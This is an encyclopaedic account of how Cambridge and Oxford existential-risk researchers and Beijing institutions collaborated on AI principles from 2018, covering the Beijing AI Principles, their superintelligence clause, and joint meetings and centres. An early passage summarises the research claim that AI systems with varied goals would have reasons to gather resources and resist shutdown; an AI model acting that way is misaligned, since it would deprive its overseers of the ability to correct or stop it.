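# Western existential-risk centres and Chinese institutions on AI principles: the Beijing AI Principles, the Cambridge collaboration and what came of them

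## Who took part, and what did each side want?

From about 2018, researchers at a few Western centres that study threats to humanity's survival worked with Chinese scholars on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the Western participants belonged to two centres at the University of Cambridge. Most of the Chinese participants worked in Beijing, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that opened in November 2018. In May 2019 BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, which encourage research on the risks of AI far more capable than people. A joint China-UK research centre followed that November, and in 2020 five of the scholars argued in a paper that the barriers to cooperation between cultures are lower than they look.

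The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of our species. Specialists usually extend the term to disasters that people would survive but from which civilisation would never recover. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Chinese researchers often call much the same thing strong AI. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which handles one particular task and made up most of the AI in daily use at the time. Superintelligence means AI whose general intelligence far exceeds that of humans.

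### The Western centres

The oldest of the Western bodies was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005. It turned to AI partly by accident. According to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI researchers also formalised two claims behind the fear of superintelligent AI. One is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so intelligence alone doesn't ensure good behaviour. The other is that very different goals give a system the same reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, which makes dangerous behaviour common unless designers prevent it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted, however, that AI scientists disagree over whether powerful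 AI could ever threaten humanity, and that some policy specialists think the subject distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased sentencing.

FHI's interest in China followed from its work on races to build AI. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build powerful AI, each able to move faster by cutting safety work. If the winner takes everything, each team has a reason to cut more than it would like. Any country with strong laboratories can therefore affect the safety of people everywhere. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding published a long FHI report on China's AI capabilities, which by Sandberg's account corrected several widespread misconceptions about US-China competition. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, according to its memorial site.

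The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) followed in October 2016, with a ten-year, £10 million grant and a remit wider than catastrophe. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes projects on aligning AI with human values, on fairness, on democracy and on the stories people tell about machines. The two centres share a programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), whose *Governance, ethics and responsible innovation* gives the clearest account of why Cambridge looked to Asia. It argues that people from many cultures should shape AI's principles because AI will have global effects wherever people develop it, and it puts particular weight on links to "leading Asian thinkers,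 technologists and institutions".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit founded in 2014, does less research of its own and more convening, grant-making and campaigning. It coordinated the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which grew out of a conference in California that year. Signatories agreed that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that superintelligence should serve "all humanity rather than one state or organization". That view is hard to reconcile with leaving China out, and FLI offered the text in Chinese.

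These four centres shared founders and staff, so fewer people took part than the number of centres suggests. Price helped found both Cambridge centres, and Tallinn co-founded FLI as well as CSER. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh managed an Oxford programme on future technology from 2011 to 2014, was CSER's founding executive director, helped develop CFI and now directs AI:FAR, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. Jess Whittlestone, who trained in mathematics, philosophy and behavioural science, was AI:FAR's deputy director before she became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Jess Whittlestone*. Yang Liu, a philosopher at Cambridge, also worked with colleagues in Beijing.

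### The Chinese institutions and the state

None of the Chinese partners was a ministry, but their distance from government varied a good deal.

BAAI was close to the government. Deng (2018) reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* that the science minister and the mayor of Beijing witnessed its founding on 14 November 2018, and that the city and Haidian district governments direct and support it. Its other backers include Peking and Tsinghua universities and companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The scholars it funds have a fair amount of freedom. They may pursue any AI project except those on an unpublished list, according to *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), an article from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

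The Institute of Automation (CASIA), part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, employs Yi Zeng, the most important figure on the Chinese side. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Zeng was the founding director of BAAI's ethics centre, led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, helped to draft China's national principles, sits on the national committee for AI governance and has served on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He is the Chinese scholar most associated with warnings about AGI, but he also leads work on a brain-inspired architecture meant as a step towards it.

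Peking University is a public university, and its philosophers wanted to help shape policy. Its Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity opened on 17 November 2018, three days after BAAI, and Price helped to unveil it. The programme, Peking University's *Inaugural Ceremony of the PKU Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity* (2018), lists national ethical rules for AI, robotics and biotechnology among the centre's initial research areas. Price, Yang Liu, Zeng, Bing Song and the Peking University philosopher Zhe Liu were all on the programme of the conference that followed, "Building Trust for Beneficial AI". Speakers covered Confucian role ethics and Hobbes, and Tiejun Huang, BAAI's new dean, gave a talk called "Why is Strong AI Possible?" Price, Song and Zhe Liu moderated the closing round table on a future network.

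Song, a former capital markets lawyer and Goldman Sachs executive, directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a private think tank in Los Angeles. The institute committed $25.5 million to a research centre at Peking University. Song and Zhe Liu co-directed the centre, which opened in December 2018. The institute was foreign but had access to China's leadership. It described a conference series at which its council met Chinese political leaders, including Xi Jinping.

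Tencent Research Institute is the in-house policy think tank of Tencent, the private company behind the messaging service WeChat. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues explain in *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* that the government picked Tencent as a "national champion" for AI in medical diagnosis. National champions agree to work on the state's strategic aims and in return get easier access to finance and preference in bidding for contracts.

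These connections made the Chinese partners worth talking to, because they could take ideas to official committees. The connections also make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a partner was giving a scholar's opinion or an approved one.

### Principles without force

Between 2016 and 2020, governments, companies, professional bodies and campaigners published many lists of AI principles. Hundreds of people from six continents contributed to the guidelines of the IEEE, an engineers' association. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, charities and research institutes that included Baidu, adopted eight tenets. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of 36 mostly rich countries, issued principles that the Trump administration endorsed, and in June G20 ministers agreed on a set derived from them. As Daly and colleagues pointed out, China belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD. It therefore agreed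 to principles that other countries had largely written.

Chinese bodies produced three sets of AI principles of their own in about two months. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Danit Gal traced each set to the ministry that backed it. The Ministry of Science and Technology backed the Beijing AI Principles in May and a national expert committee's governance principles in June. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology backed a draft pledge for companies in May.

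Nearly all of these texts were non-binding, so no court or inspector enforced them, and a company that ignored them risked at most its reputation. Such texts can still establish a shared vocabulary, give people inside an institution something to cite, and suggest what later laws might cover. DigiChina called the Beijing AI Principles a potential map for future Chinese regulation, though it also found them vague. Daly and colleagues were more doubtful about AI principles in general. They thought that ethical debate far removed from engineers has hardly any practical effect, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build such principles into working systems. Principles on superintelligence were even harder to apply because no such system existed in 2019, so a clause on the subject could influence little beyond research and attention.

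### The 2017 plan

The Chinese texts also answered a request from above. In July 2017 the State Council, China's chief administrative body, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Roberts and colleagues link the new priority partly to March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol while more than 280 million people in China watched live. The State Council set targets in three stages:

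| By | Value of the AI industry | Technology | Ethics and law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | competitive with other major powers | first norms, policies and regulations in vital areas |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | a major breakthrough in basic theory, with some applications leading the world | wider ethical standards, with a basis in law |
| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan | the world's centre of AI innovation | further upgrades to laws and standards |

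The plan's English translation was later disputed. Roberts and colleagues read the document as more a "wish list" than a central command: the national government sets aims and offers rewards, and local governments and companies choose which aims to pursue. BAAI was one of the city of Beijing's responses. The entries in the right-hand column matter most here because they gave Chinese ethicists an official reason to write principles. The plan also had an international aim, which Roberts and colleagues summarise as making China the driving force in defining ethical norms and standards for AI.

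### The motives

The Western side mainly wanted to prevent a race. Brian Tse, who later founded the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, made this case at a conference on beneficial AGI in January 2019. In *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, Tse (2019) began by warning that the late stages of AGI development could become a competition with no time for safety precautions. To prevent this, he proposed joint technical research on safety, Chinese membership of industry alliances, an international network of experts, and work to connect Chinese and Western principles.

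Tse also wanted his audience to know that people in China already had this worry. He quoted Zhihua Zhou, a leading machine-learning researcher, who thought that serious researchers should not touch strong AI at all, and the philosopher Tingyang Zhao, who feared an irreversible end to human history. He also cited Tencent's principle that any future AGI or superintelligence should serve the interests of humanity. These examples show that some people in China shared the concern, but not how common it was. The same slides include a Tencent vice-president's statement that building AGI was one of the company's AI laboratory's three strategic directions.

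The second Western motive was legitimacy. Researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and California could hardly claim to speak for humanity's long-term future on their own, and a safety norm that Chinese laboratories had no part in would not have covered some of the most important laboratories.

Chinese participants stood to gain a voice in a conversation that Western institutions had begun. Gal reported that in March 2019, during China's annual parliamentary session, the head of Baidu submitted a proposal that called for sharing distinctively Chinese wisdom with the international AI ethics community. Zeng brought in the idea of harmony from Chinese philosophy, in which forms of life evolve together and do not compete. DigiChina observed that a central role in writing standards would also help China secure a prominent place in future markets.

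How much to trust the cooperative language depends on who used it. Roberts and colleagues found that Chinese officials worried about an arms race in military AI, but China supported a ban only on using autonomous weapons, not on developing or producing them. The researchers suspected that propaganda partly explained this. This is evidence about the state's diplomacy, but we can infer little from it about what Zeng or Zhe Liu believed.

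The two sides' aims were compatible but not the same. A Cambridge researcher who feared an AI race needed Chinese partners to take AGI seriously as a danger. A scholar in Beijing could gain an audience abroad by writing about harmony, privacy or sustainable development without mentioning superintelligence, although the Beijing AI Principles did mention it.

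## What do the Beijing AI Principles say about superintelligence, and where did the clause come from?

The Beijing AI Principles address superintelligence in two sentences, in the last of their fifteen points. The other fourteen points concern AI in general, and most of them resemble points in Western lists of AI principles from the time.

### The fifteen principles

The principles fall into three groups in the English text, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*:

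| Part | Principles |
| --- | --- |
| Research and development (7) | Do Good; For Humanity; Be Responsible; Control Risks; Be Ethical; Be Diverse and Inclusive; Open and Share |
| Use (3) | Use Wisely and Properly; Informed-consent; Education and Training |
| Governance (5) | Optimizing Employment; Harmony and Cooperation; Adaptation and Moderation; Subdivision and Implementation; Long-term Planning |

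The drafters wanted developers to respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights, to reduce discrimination, and to make systems easier to explain and audit. They favoured open platforms so that nobody could monopolise data. Users should understand a system well enough to run it as its designers intended. People whose interests a system affects should give informed consent, with some way to withdraw their data or end the service if circumstances change. The drafters also urged caution about applications that could have very large effects on employment.

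The most distinctively Chinese language is in the preamble, which states that AI should help build a "community of common destiny". This stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy also appears in DigiChina's *Translation* of the preamble to the national governance principles of June 2019.

Yi Zeng led the drafting, and BAAI released the text on 25 May 2019. By BAAI's account, Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed it the same day. The alliance included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Endorsing the principles through an alliance commits a company to less than signing them itself. Tiejun Huang, BAAI's dean, may also have been the alliance's secretary general. The Future of Life Institute's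 *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a booklet for a conference he attended that January, gives him that title at an alliance with almost the same name.

The release must have been on 25 May, because Xinhua published its report on 26 May and placed the event on the day before, a Saturday. Some reports give the date as 28 May, including an article on the Chinese technology news site TechNode and the introduction to New America's *Translation* of the national principles.

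Accounts of the government's part also differ. In her essay for Nesta, Danit Gal wrote that BAAI drafted the text in consultation with a range of interested groups. TechNode thought the Ministry of Science and Technology had very likely approved its publication. Hannover Messe's *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, a news item from a German trade fair, makes the strongest claim, that the ministry and the city government commissioned the code. The item draws partly on an *MIT Technology Review* article which, in the copy on the website EISMD, describes the ministry and the city as BAAI's backers. That backing doesn't show that they commissioned the text, so the claim needs better evidence.

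Whatever the ministry did, the Beijing principles were non-binding, like most texts of their kind. The State Council neither wrote nor endorsed them, according to TechNode. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, an assessment by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the national principles that followed in June as the most official statement of the country's approach. According to New America, Zeng and Huang were both on the committee that wrote the national principles, so they had a second and more official outlet within weeks.

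The Beijing AI Principles were also a way to reach foreigners. BAAI issued them in English, and on their release Zeng spoke of "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". According to TechNode, this was new because many Chinese researchers could read Western statements on AI ethics, but few people abroad knew what Baidu or Tencent had said, as their representatives had mostly spoken in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

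### The clause on superintelligence

Under the heading Long-term Planning, the Beijing AI Principles state that "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence "should be encouraged", and that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI will always benefit society and nature. *Beijing's AI Principles* (2019), a set of notes based on the Chinese original, reports no significant difference between the Chinese and English versions apart from some mistranslations. The English is therefore a fair guide to the clause, though not to every shade of meaning.

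Research is the only activity the clause encourages. "Continuous" implies steady work over many years, but the drafters gave no budget or topics. They could have meant technical work on keeping a powerful system under human control, studies of its effects on society, or both. "Potential risks" is just as broad and could cover anything from unemployment to extinction. Zeng had earlier used the stronger word "existential" as well. A slide that Tse showed in January 2019 quotes the aims of a course in which Zeng wanted students to learn to "prevent existential and potential risks", but the principles kept only "potential".

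The phrase "strategic designs" is harder to interpret and might refer to the architecture of a safe machine, a national plan or an agreement between laboratories. The drafters asked only for such designs to be considered and didn't name who should do it, so no ministry, company or committee has to do anything. They also set no threshold, such as a level of capability at which developers should stop and run tests. A company could train increasingly capable systems and do no safety research of its own without breaching the clause.

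The clause's aim is for AI to stay beneficial indefinitely, presumably even after superintelligence arrives. The drafters thus assumed that superintelligence was something to prepare for, and left out the option of not building it.

Augmented intelligence looks out of place beside AGI. Companies generally use the term for software that helps people think, and sometimes as a reassuring alternative to talk of thinking machines. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) quotes IBM's view that its systems would not realistically become conscious and should "augment human intelligence". If the clause used the term this way, it would treat office-assistant software as a long-term danger, along with superintelligence.

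A talk Zeng gave in November 2020 suggests a better reading. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) described machines becoming more human and people becoming more mechanical, until both end as what he called "super intelligent conscious living becomings". He applied that label to AGI, superintelligence and augmented intelligence, the last of which probably means people whose minds technology has enhanced. The clause would then cover every route Zeng saw to minds beyond today's human ones. However, the talk came eighteen months after the principles, so we can't be sure that the other drafters and the endorsers understood the term this way in 2019.

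Three of the other principles also affect how much protection the text offers against a dangerous AGI. Under Control Risks, developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems. Researchers on superintelligence fear loss of control, but the principle's stated purposes are secure data, a secure system and a safe environment around it. These suit a driverless car or a hospital database better than a machine that outthinks its operators.

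The Harmony and Cooperation principle includes the hope that wide cooperation will avoid a "malicious AI race". The word "malicious" weakens the point, because in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a race can be dangerous even if nobody means any harm, and probably nobody would call a race between well-meaning companies malicious. The principles don't define the word, and the translation may be partly responsible for the problem.

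The Adaptation and Moderation principle works against early rules on AGI. It ties governance to the state of the technology, so that rules don't get in the way of proper uses. This is sensible for most products, but for AGI it would delay firm measures until the technology was close or already in use. People who fear a late-stage race with no time for precautions would consider that far too late. The principle is at least consistent with the AGI clause, which calls for research and planning but sets no rules.

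### How other texts treated AGI

The Asilomar AI Principles had gone a good deal further in 2017. Five of the 23 principles concern longer-term issues. They call for planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to the expected harm, and for strict safety and control measures on systems that can improve or copy themselves. The Beijing clause includes none of these points. However, individuals signed the Asilomar principles, while China's two most prestigious universities and an alliance that included the country's largest internet companies endorsed the Beijing text.

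The IEEE also had a committee on the safety of AGI and superintelligence, and the second version of its guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017), had a chapter on the topic. The committee had close ties to the existential-risk field. According to the Future of Life Institute's booklet, one co-chair, Richard Mallah, worked at the institute, and the other, Malo Bourgon, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risks of superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues noted that the IEEE also held that AI should always remain "subordinate to human judgment and control". The Beijing text has a quite different guiding philosophy, "Optimizing Symbiosis". In his 2020 talk Zeng traced the idea to Confucian harmony, which he extended from families and countries to relations between people and AI.

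Official bodies in the West wrote much less about AGI. In a footnote to its April 2019 guidelines, the European Union's expert group mentioned AGI and superintelligence as possible long-term concerns and added that many people think them unrealistic. The OECD principles, published on 22 May, three days before the Beijing text, don't mention AGI. TechNode described the OECD principles as five principles and five suggestions to governments, each a sentence long. It thought the Beijing text had more substance, partly because of its clause on AGI and superintelligence.

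Gal was too generous in calling the long-term outlook of the Beijing principles unique in the world, since the Asilomar principles also had one. It would be fairer to call the clause unusual for a text with government backing.

### Zeng's work before May 2019

Much of the clause's wording comes from the paper in which Zeng and colleagues discussed IBM. They published it in December 2018, about five months before the Beijing AI Principles. The paper surveys 27 sets of AI principles from charities, professional bodies, governments and companies.

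The researchers chose ten topics, including privacy, fairness, safety and "AGI/ASI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), and gave each a list of keywords. They then expanded the lists with words of similar meaning, which they found using a language tool trained on news articles. A set of principles counted as covering a topic if it contained any word on that topic's list. Only one of the 27 sets covered all ten topics. The software company SAP's principles missed three, including AGI/ASI. Zeng and colleagues warned that a gap might reflect a different emphasis rather than a lack of thought. The measure is also crude, because a passing mention counts as much as a long discussion. The two sentences in the Beijing text would cover AGI as fully as the five longer-term principles from Asilomar.

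The survey ends with three recommendations, and the Beijing AI Principles contain something close to each of them:

| Recommendation, December 2018 | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Academia and industry should give more weight to safety | Control Risks: keep improving robustness, reliability and controllability |
| "Long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI" | Long-term Planning: research on risks, and "strategic designs" |
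| Move from human-centred design to harmony between people and future AI | Harmony and Cooperation: the philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" |

The match on AGI is particularly close. Zeng and colleagues found that most of the 27 texts left out AGI and superintelligence, and argued that "long-term planning" would allow "arrangements for potential risks in advance". The clause repeats "long-term planning" and "potential risks", and uses the paper's "strategic design" in the plural. The paper also makes it more likely that "strategic designs" meant preparations of any kind rather than the architecture of a particular machine.

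Zeng had already helped to produce the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (2018). Their safety principle, which Tse put on a slide, calls for designs that avoid safety problems "for themselves, other AI, and human". Whoever included AI among the things to keep safe was probably thinking of machines far more advanced than those of 2018. The principles covered eight of the ten topics in the survey, though in little detail.

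Zeng's work on brain-inspired AI gave him a further reason to think about AGI. His entry in the Future of Life Institute's booklet describes him as devoted to creating beneficial, conscious "living becomings", and anyone who hopes to build such beings has to ask how people will live with them. *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a later set of his slides, links AGI and superintelligence with three ideals of character: the Confucian exemplary person, the Taoist pure soul and the Buddha. Western writing on superintelligence rarely makes such links.

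Others in China also discussed the topic. Tse cited Tencent's principle on AGI and Tieniu Tan, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who called the leap from narrow to general AI an inevitable trend. He also reported that in an international survey of AI researchers, the median estimate among Chinese respondents was that AI would exceed human performance in 28 years.

### The meeting in Puerto Rico

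The best-documented contact between the drafters and the Western centres took place in early January 2019, less than five months before the release of the principles. The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, philosophers, lawyers and economists to Puerto Rico for a five-day meeting on beneficial AGI, which began with a technical workshop and continued with a larger conference.

The Chinese guests gave talks and sat on panels, as the programme in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) shows. On 5 January Huang joined a panel called "Should we build superintelligence?" with John Havens, who ran the IEEE's ethics initiative. The next morning Zeng debated possible paths to AGI with Nick Bostrom, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Irina Higgins of DeepMind. That afternoon Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a talk on racing and cooperation. Directly afterwards, Bing Song of the Berggruen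 Institute joined a panel on cooperation between governments, which Gal moderated. Jason Si, the dean of Tencent Research Institute, then discussed cooperation between universities and companies on a panel that Tse moderated. Jeff Cao, also of Tencent Research Institute, spoke about laws and institutions on the final day.

The participants' booklet also includes Hang Su, a Tsinghua computer scientist who worked on robust and interpretable AI. CSER (2019) lists Ó hÉigeartaigh, Haydn Belfield, Shahar Avin and Yang Liu among its researchers who attended, along with several affiliates and advisers.

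The man who led the drafting and the dean of the institute that released the text therefore both discussed AGI in public with leading Western thinkers on its risks, a few months before the clause appeared. This makes influence possible, but the records don't show that either group passed a suggestion to the other. The programme lists speakers and titles but not arguments, and the Future of Life Institute posted videos and slides only where the speaker agreed. The programme, the booklet and CSER's report don't mention plans for a Chinese set of principles. BAAI's account of the drafting credits Zeng and no foreign adviser.

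Zeng had called for long-term planning on AGI in print the month before the meeting, which also counts against the meeting as the source. So does the example of four other guests in Puerto Rico. According to the Future of Life Institute's booklet, Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe were members of the OECD's expert group, and Jaan Tallinn and Francesca Rossi belonged to the European Union's. Yet the OECD text left AGI out and the European one mentioned it only in a footnote. Attending the meeting, or even having worried about AGI for years as Tallinn had, evidently wasn't enough to get the subject into a set of principles. It needed a lead drafter who wanted it there, as the Beijing text had.

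But Zeng had Western contacts before the Puerto Rico meeting, so Chinese and Western influences were already hard to separate. He was a fellow of the Berggruen Institute, and in November 2018, a few weeks before the survey came out, he was on the programme of a conference at Peking University with Huw Price and Yang Liu. That conference is unlikely to have given him the idea, since a survey of 27 texts probably took more than a few weeks.

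A better case for Western influence rests on what Zeng and Huang read. The 27 texts in the survey include the Asilomar principles and the charter of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. The charter is entirely about AGI. Zeng noticed that most principles omit AGI, so he had almost certainly seen some that include it. A chart of schools of thought in his 2020 talk places the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley alongside his own "harmonious AI". Huang also knew of this Western work. Tse quoted his response to the news that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. On an optimistic view, Huang expected AGI "within 15-30 years".

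Most likely, Western authors helped make superintelligence a topic that AI principles might cover, and Zeng then decided to include it, in words he had already used and for reasons partly his own. Ideas also travelled in the other direction. In Puerto Rico, Tse presented Zeng's principles and asked the audience to support an emerging "Beijing Consensus in AI safety". A clear account from Zeng of how he wrote the clause could still change this conclusion.

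### Reception in 2019

Most early readers were more interested in Beijing publishing ethical principles at all than in superintelligence. *MIT Technology Review* published "Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?" on 31 May, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Media coverage*. The article, as reproduced by EISMD, suggested that the code might signal a willingness in Beijing to rethink its use of AI, and described it as remarkably similar to Western frameworks. CMS's *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), a law firm's comment under the same headline, also described the principles as consistent with those of Western companies and governments.

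Hannover Messe's report accepted that the code broadly agreed with Western values but warned that its wording was general enough to allow quite different interpretations. *Beijing's AI Principles* raised the possibility that the code's general language and brief presentation meant little effort had gone into it.

TechNode had the most to say for and against the principles. It called them bland on the surface but argued that they moved the global discussion forward, and that no norm on AI would be effective without China. It also said that the drafting team had a good record and probably meant what it wrote, but that the government's mass surveillance made the document hard to take seriously.

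Gal was warmer, praising the text's detailed, practical goals, its long-term outlook and its use of Chinese philosophy. She was also an associate fellow of CFI and had moderated a panel in Puerto Rico, so her praise came from inside the network that had hoped for such a text.

The clause on superintelligence received little publicity in China, at least from the state news agency, Xinhua, whose summary for foreign readers covered human values, privacy, risk, inclusiveness and jobs but not AGI. TechNode quoted Chris Byrd, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the Western centres, who thought that the world had enough AI principles and that it was time to get into the details.

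## What did the Western centres and Chinese scholars do together?

Scholars in Cambridge and Beijing began working together about a year before the Beijing AI Principles came out. Between May 2018 and the end of 2022 they held a handful of meetings, founded a joint research centre, published a paper and started a small series of translations. Researchers connected with Oxford worked separately, mostly on translation. Nearly all the information about this work comes from the people who organised it, so it is good evidence of what took place but weaker on how much it mattered.

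| Date | Activity | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 May 2018 | "Trust in AI" sessions at a UN summit in Geneva | Transcripts, a Chinese speaker's slides, an outside report |
| From 2018 | Translations by researchers connected with Oxford | A newsletter, a Chinese version of OpenAI's charter |
| 11–12 July 2019 | Invitation-only workshop in Cambridge | A notice of its aims, and points that went into the 2020 paper |
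| 4 November 2019 | Launch of the China-UK research centre in Beijing | An announcement, with speakers and guests |
| 2020 | Joint paper on barriers to cooperation | The paper, in English, Chinese and Japanese |
| 28–29 September 2020 | Online dialogue between the British and Chinese science academies | An eight-page summary |
| 2021 | Translation series | Five documents in two volumes |
| 4 December 2021 | Workshop on cross-cultural cooperation | An agenda and recordings |
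| 2022 | Third workshop in the series | Speakers, panel questions and recordings |

### Geneva, May 2018

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held its second AI for Good summit in Geneva on 15–17 May 2018. A joint team from CSER and CFI ran one of the summit's four tracks, on trust in AI. According to CSER's *UN Conference* (2018), Huw Price led the track with Francesca Rossi, Zoubin Ghahramani and Claire Craig. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone were on the team, and Yang Liu managed one of the three themes.

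The team had prepared nine projects, three on each of these themes: trust between developers and the communities they hope to serve, trust among developers across national and commercial borders, and the trustworthiness of the machines. Much of this had nothing to do with China, and the first project concerned mental health care. Price hoped that every project would have concrete results within twelve months, according to the transcript in ITU's *Trust in AI* (2018). Rossi presented the day as the start of TrustFactory, a long-term global incubator for such projects.

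Zhe Liu, a Peking University philosopher whom Price had invited, spoke first in the session on trust across borders. He was directing a Chinese national white paper on standards for robots, but said he was giving his own philosophical reflections and not the government's view. In ITU's *Building Trust for Beneficial AI* (2018), he argued that China had a different problem from the one Western speakers usually discussed. He saw little distrust of AI in Chinese society and a good deal of overtrust.

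Zhe Liu's main example was a fatal Tesla crash in China in January 2016, a few months before the better-known one in Florida. The driver's father said that people had put too much trust in the technology. Liu also pointed to popular culture. He had grown up with Astro Boy, a friendly robot in a Japanese cartoon, whereas Western stories often treat robots as slaves who turn on their masters. He worried most about patients and others who become attached to social robots and credit them with qualities the robots lack. He ended by asking whether trust was even the right concept for relations between people and machines.

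A few examples can't establish what more than a billion people think, and Zhe Liu himself said later in the talk that the Chinese public was increasingly worried about the risks of new technology and suspicious of companies and politicians. An engineering professor from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology objected that users didn't need to trust AI systems, because they could demand figures on accuracy and performance.

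Zhe Liu also warned against basing the discussion on fiction and films. Digital Watch's outside report on the session, *Building trust for beneficial AI* (2018), mentions this warning too. He wanted to keep to existing technology and the foreseeable near future, so he did not discuss superintelligence, although his host had co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk. Trust was a convenient common subject because a philosopher in Beijing could work on it without taking a position on AGI.

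The other two projects in the session also compared cultures or countries. Kanta Dihal of CFI presented a study of the stories that different societies tell about AI. David Danks of Carnegie Mellon University and Aimee van Wynsberghe of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics planned to compare how countries regulate driverless cars.

It is unclear how many of the nine projects met Price's twelve-month target, but the contacts continued. Two weeks after the summit, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Yang Liu joined a panel in Cambridge on Confucian ideals and Chinese AI, where Daniel Bell of Tsinghua University was the main speaker, according to CRCC Asia's *China Goes Global in Cambridge* (2018). Peking University's conference that November took its title, "Building Trust for Beneficial AI", from the Geneva track.

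### The Cambridge workshop of July 2019

Some of the same people met again in January 2019 at the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico. Price and Yang Liu then organised an invitation-only workshop, "Cross-cultural Trust for Beneficial AI", in Cambridge on 11–12 July, about seven weeks after the release of the Beijing AI Principles. According to CSER's *Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI*, they wanted to address obstacles to international cooperation and connect existing dialogue efforts between China and the West. The workshop was part of CSER's Hauser-Raspe series, and the only supporters CSER acknowledged were in Cambridge, namely CFI, CSER itself and the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College.

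Other institutions also counted the workshop among their own activities. ZLAIRE, a joint laboratory of Zhejiang University and the University of Luxembourg, described it in *Workshop at LCFI* as part of a project on the theory of AI and robots. The China-UK research centre later listed it among the highlights of its cooperation, although the centre opened four months after the workshop. Adding up the activities on each institution's website would therefore count this meeting several times.

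The workshop's participants came from Cambridge and Bath in Britain, Keio University in Japan, the universities of Peking, Fudan and Hong Kong, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Berggruen Institute's China Center. They included Zeng, Zhe Liu, Bing Song and ÓhÉigeartaigh. The institutions included no US university and no AI company, which is a serious gap for a workshop on trust, since the worst mistrust was between China and the United States.

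The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Several participants said they had attended, or knew of, workshops on the geopolitical effects of Chinese AI from which the organisers had excluded Chinese participants. They also described events where a main concern was what "should be done about China". Chinese scholars noted that people in China also misunderstand the West, tending to overlook the differences among Western societies and think only of the United States.

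Because of the rule, outsiders can't find out how many such meetings there were or who held them. Some of the reports may also be second-hand, from people who knew of a workshop but didn't attend it. The reports are still plausible, and they help to explain why the organisers wanted Chinese scholars to attend.

The workshop's most important product was the 2020 paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Zeng and Zhe Liu, which drew on the discussions in Cambridge.

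### The launch of ChinUK

The relationship became formal on 4 November 2019, when Price and Cheng-Lin Liu, vice-president of CASIA, exchanged copies of a memorandum of understanding at a ceremony in Beijing. Zeng and Price headed the new China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance (ChinUK). It was to support exchanges and collaboration between scholars in the two countries, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019). Price and three other CFI researchers, Martina Kunz, Yang Liu and Danit Gal, spoke at the first joint workshop.

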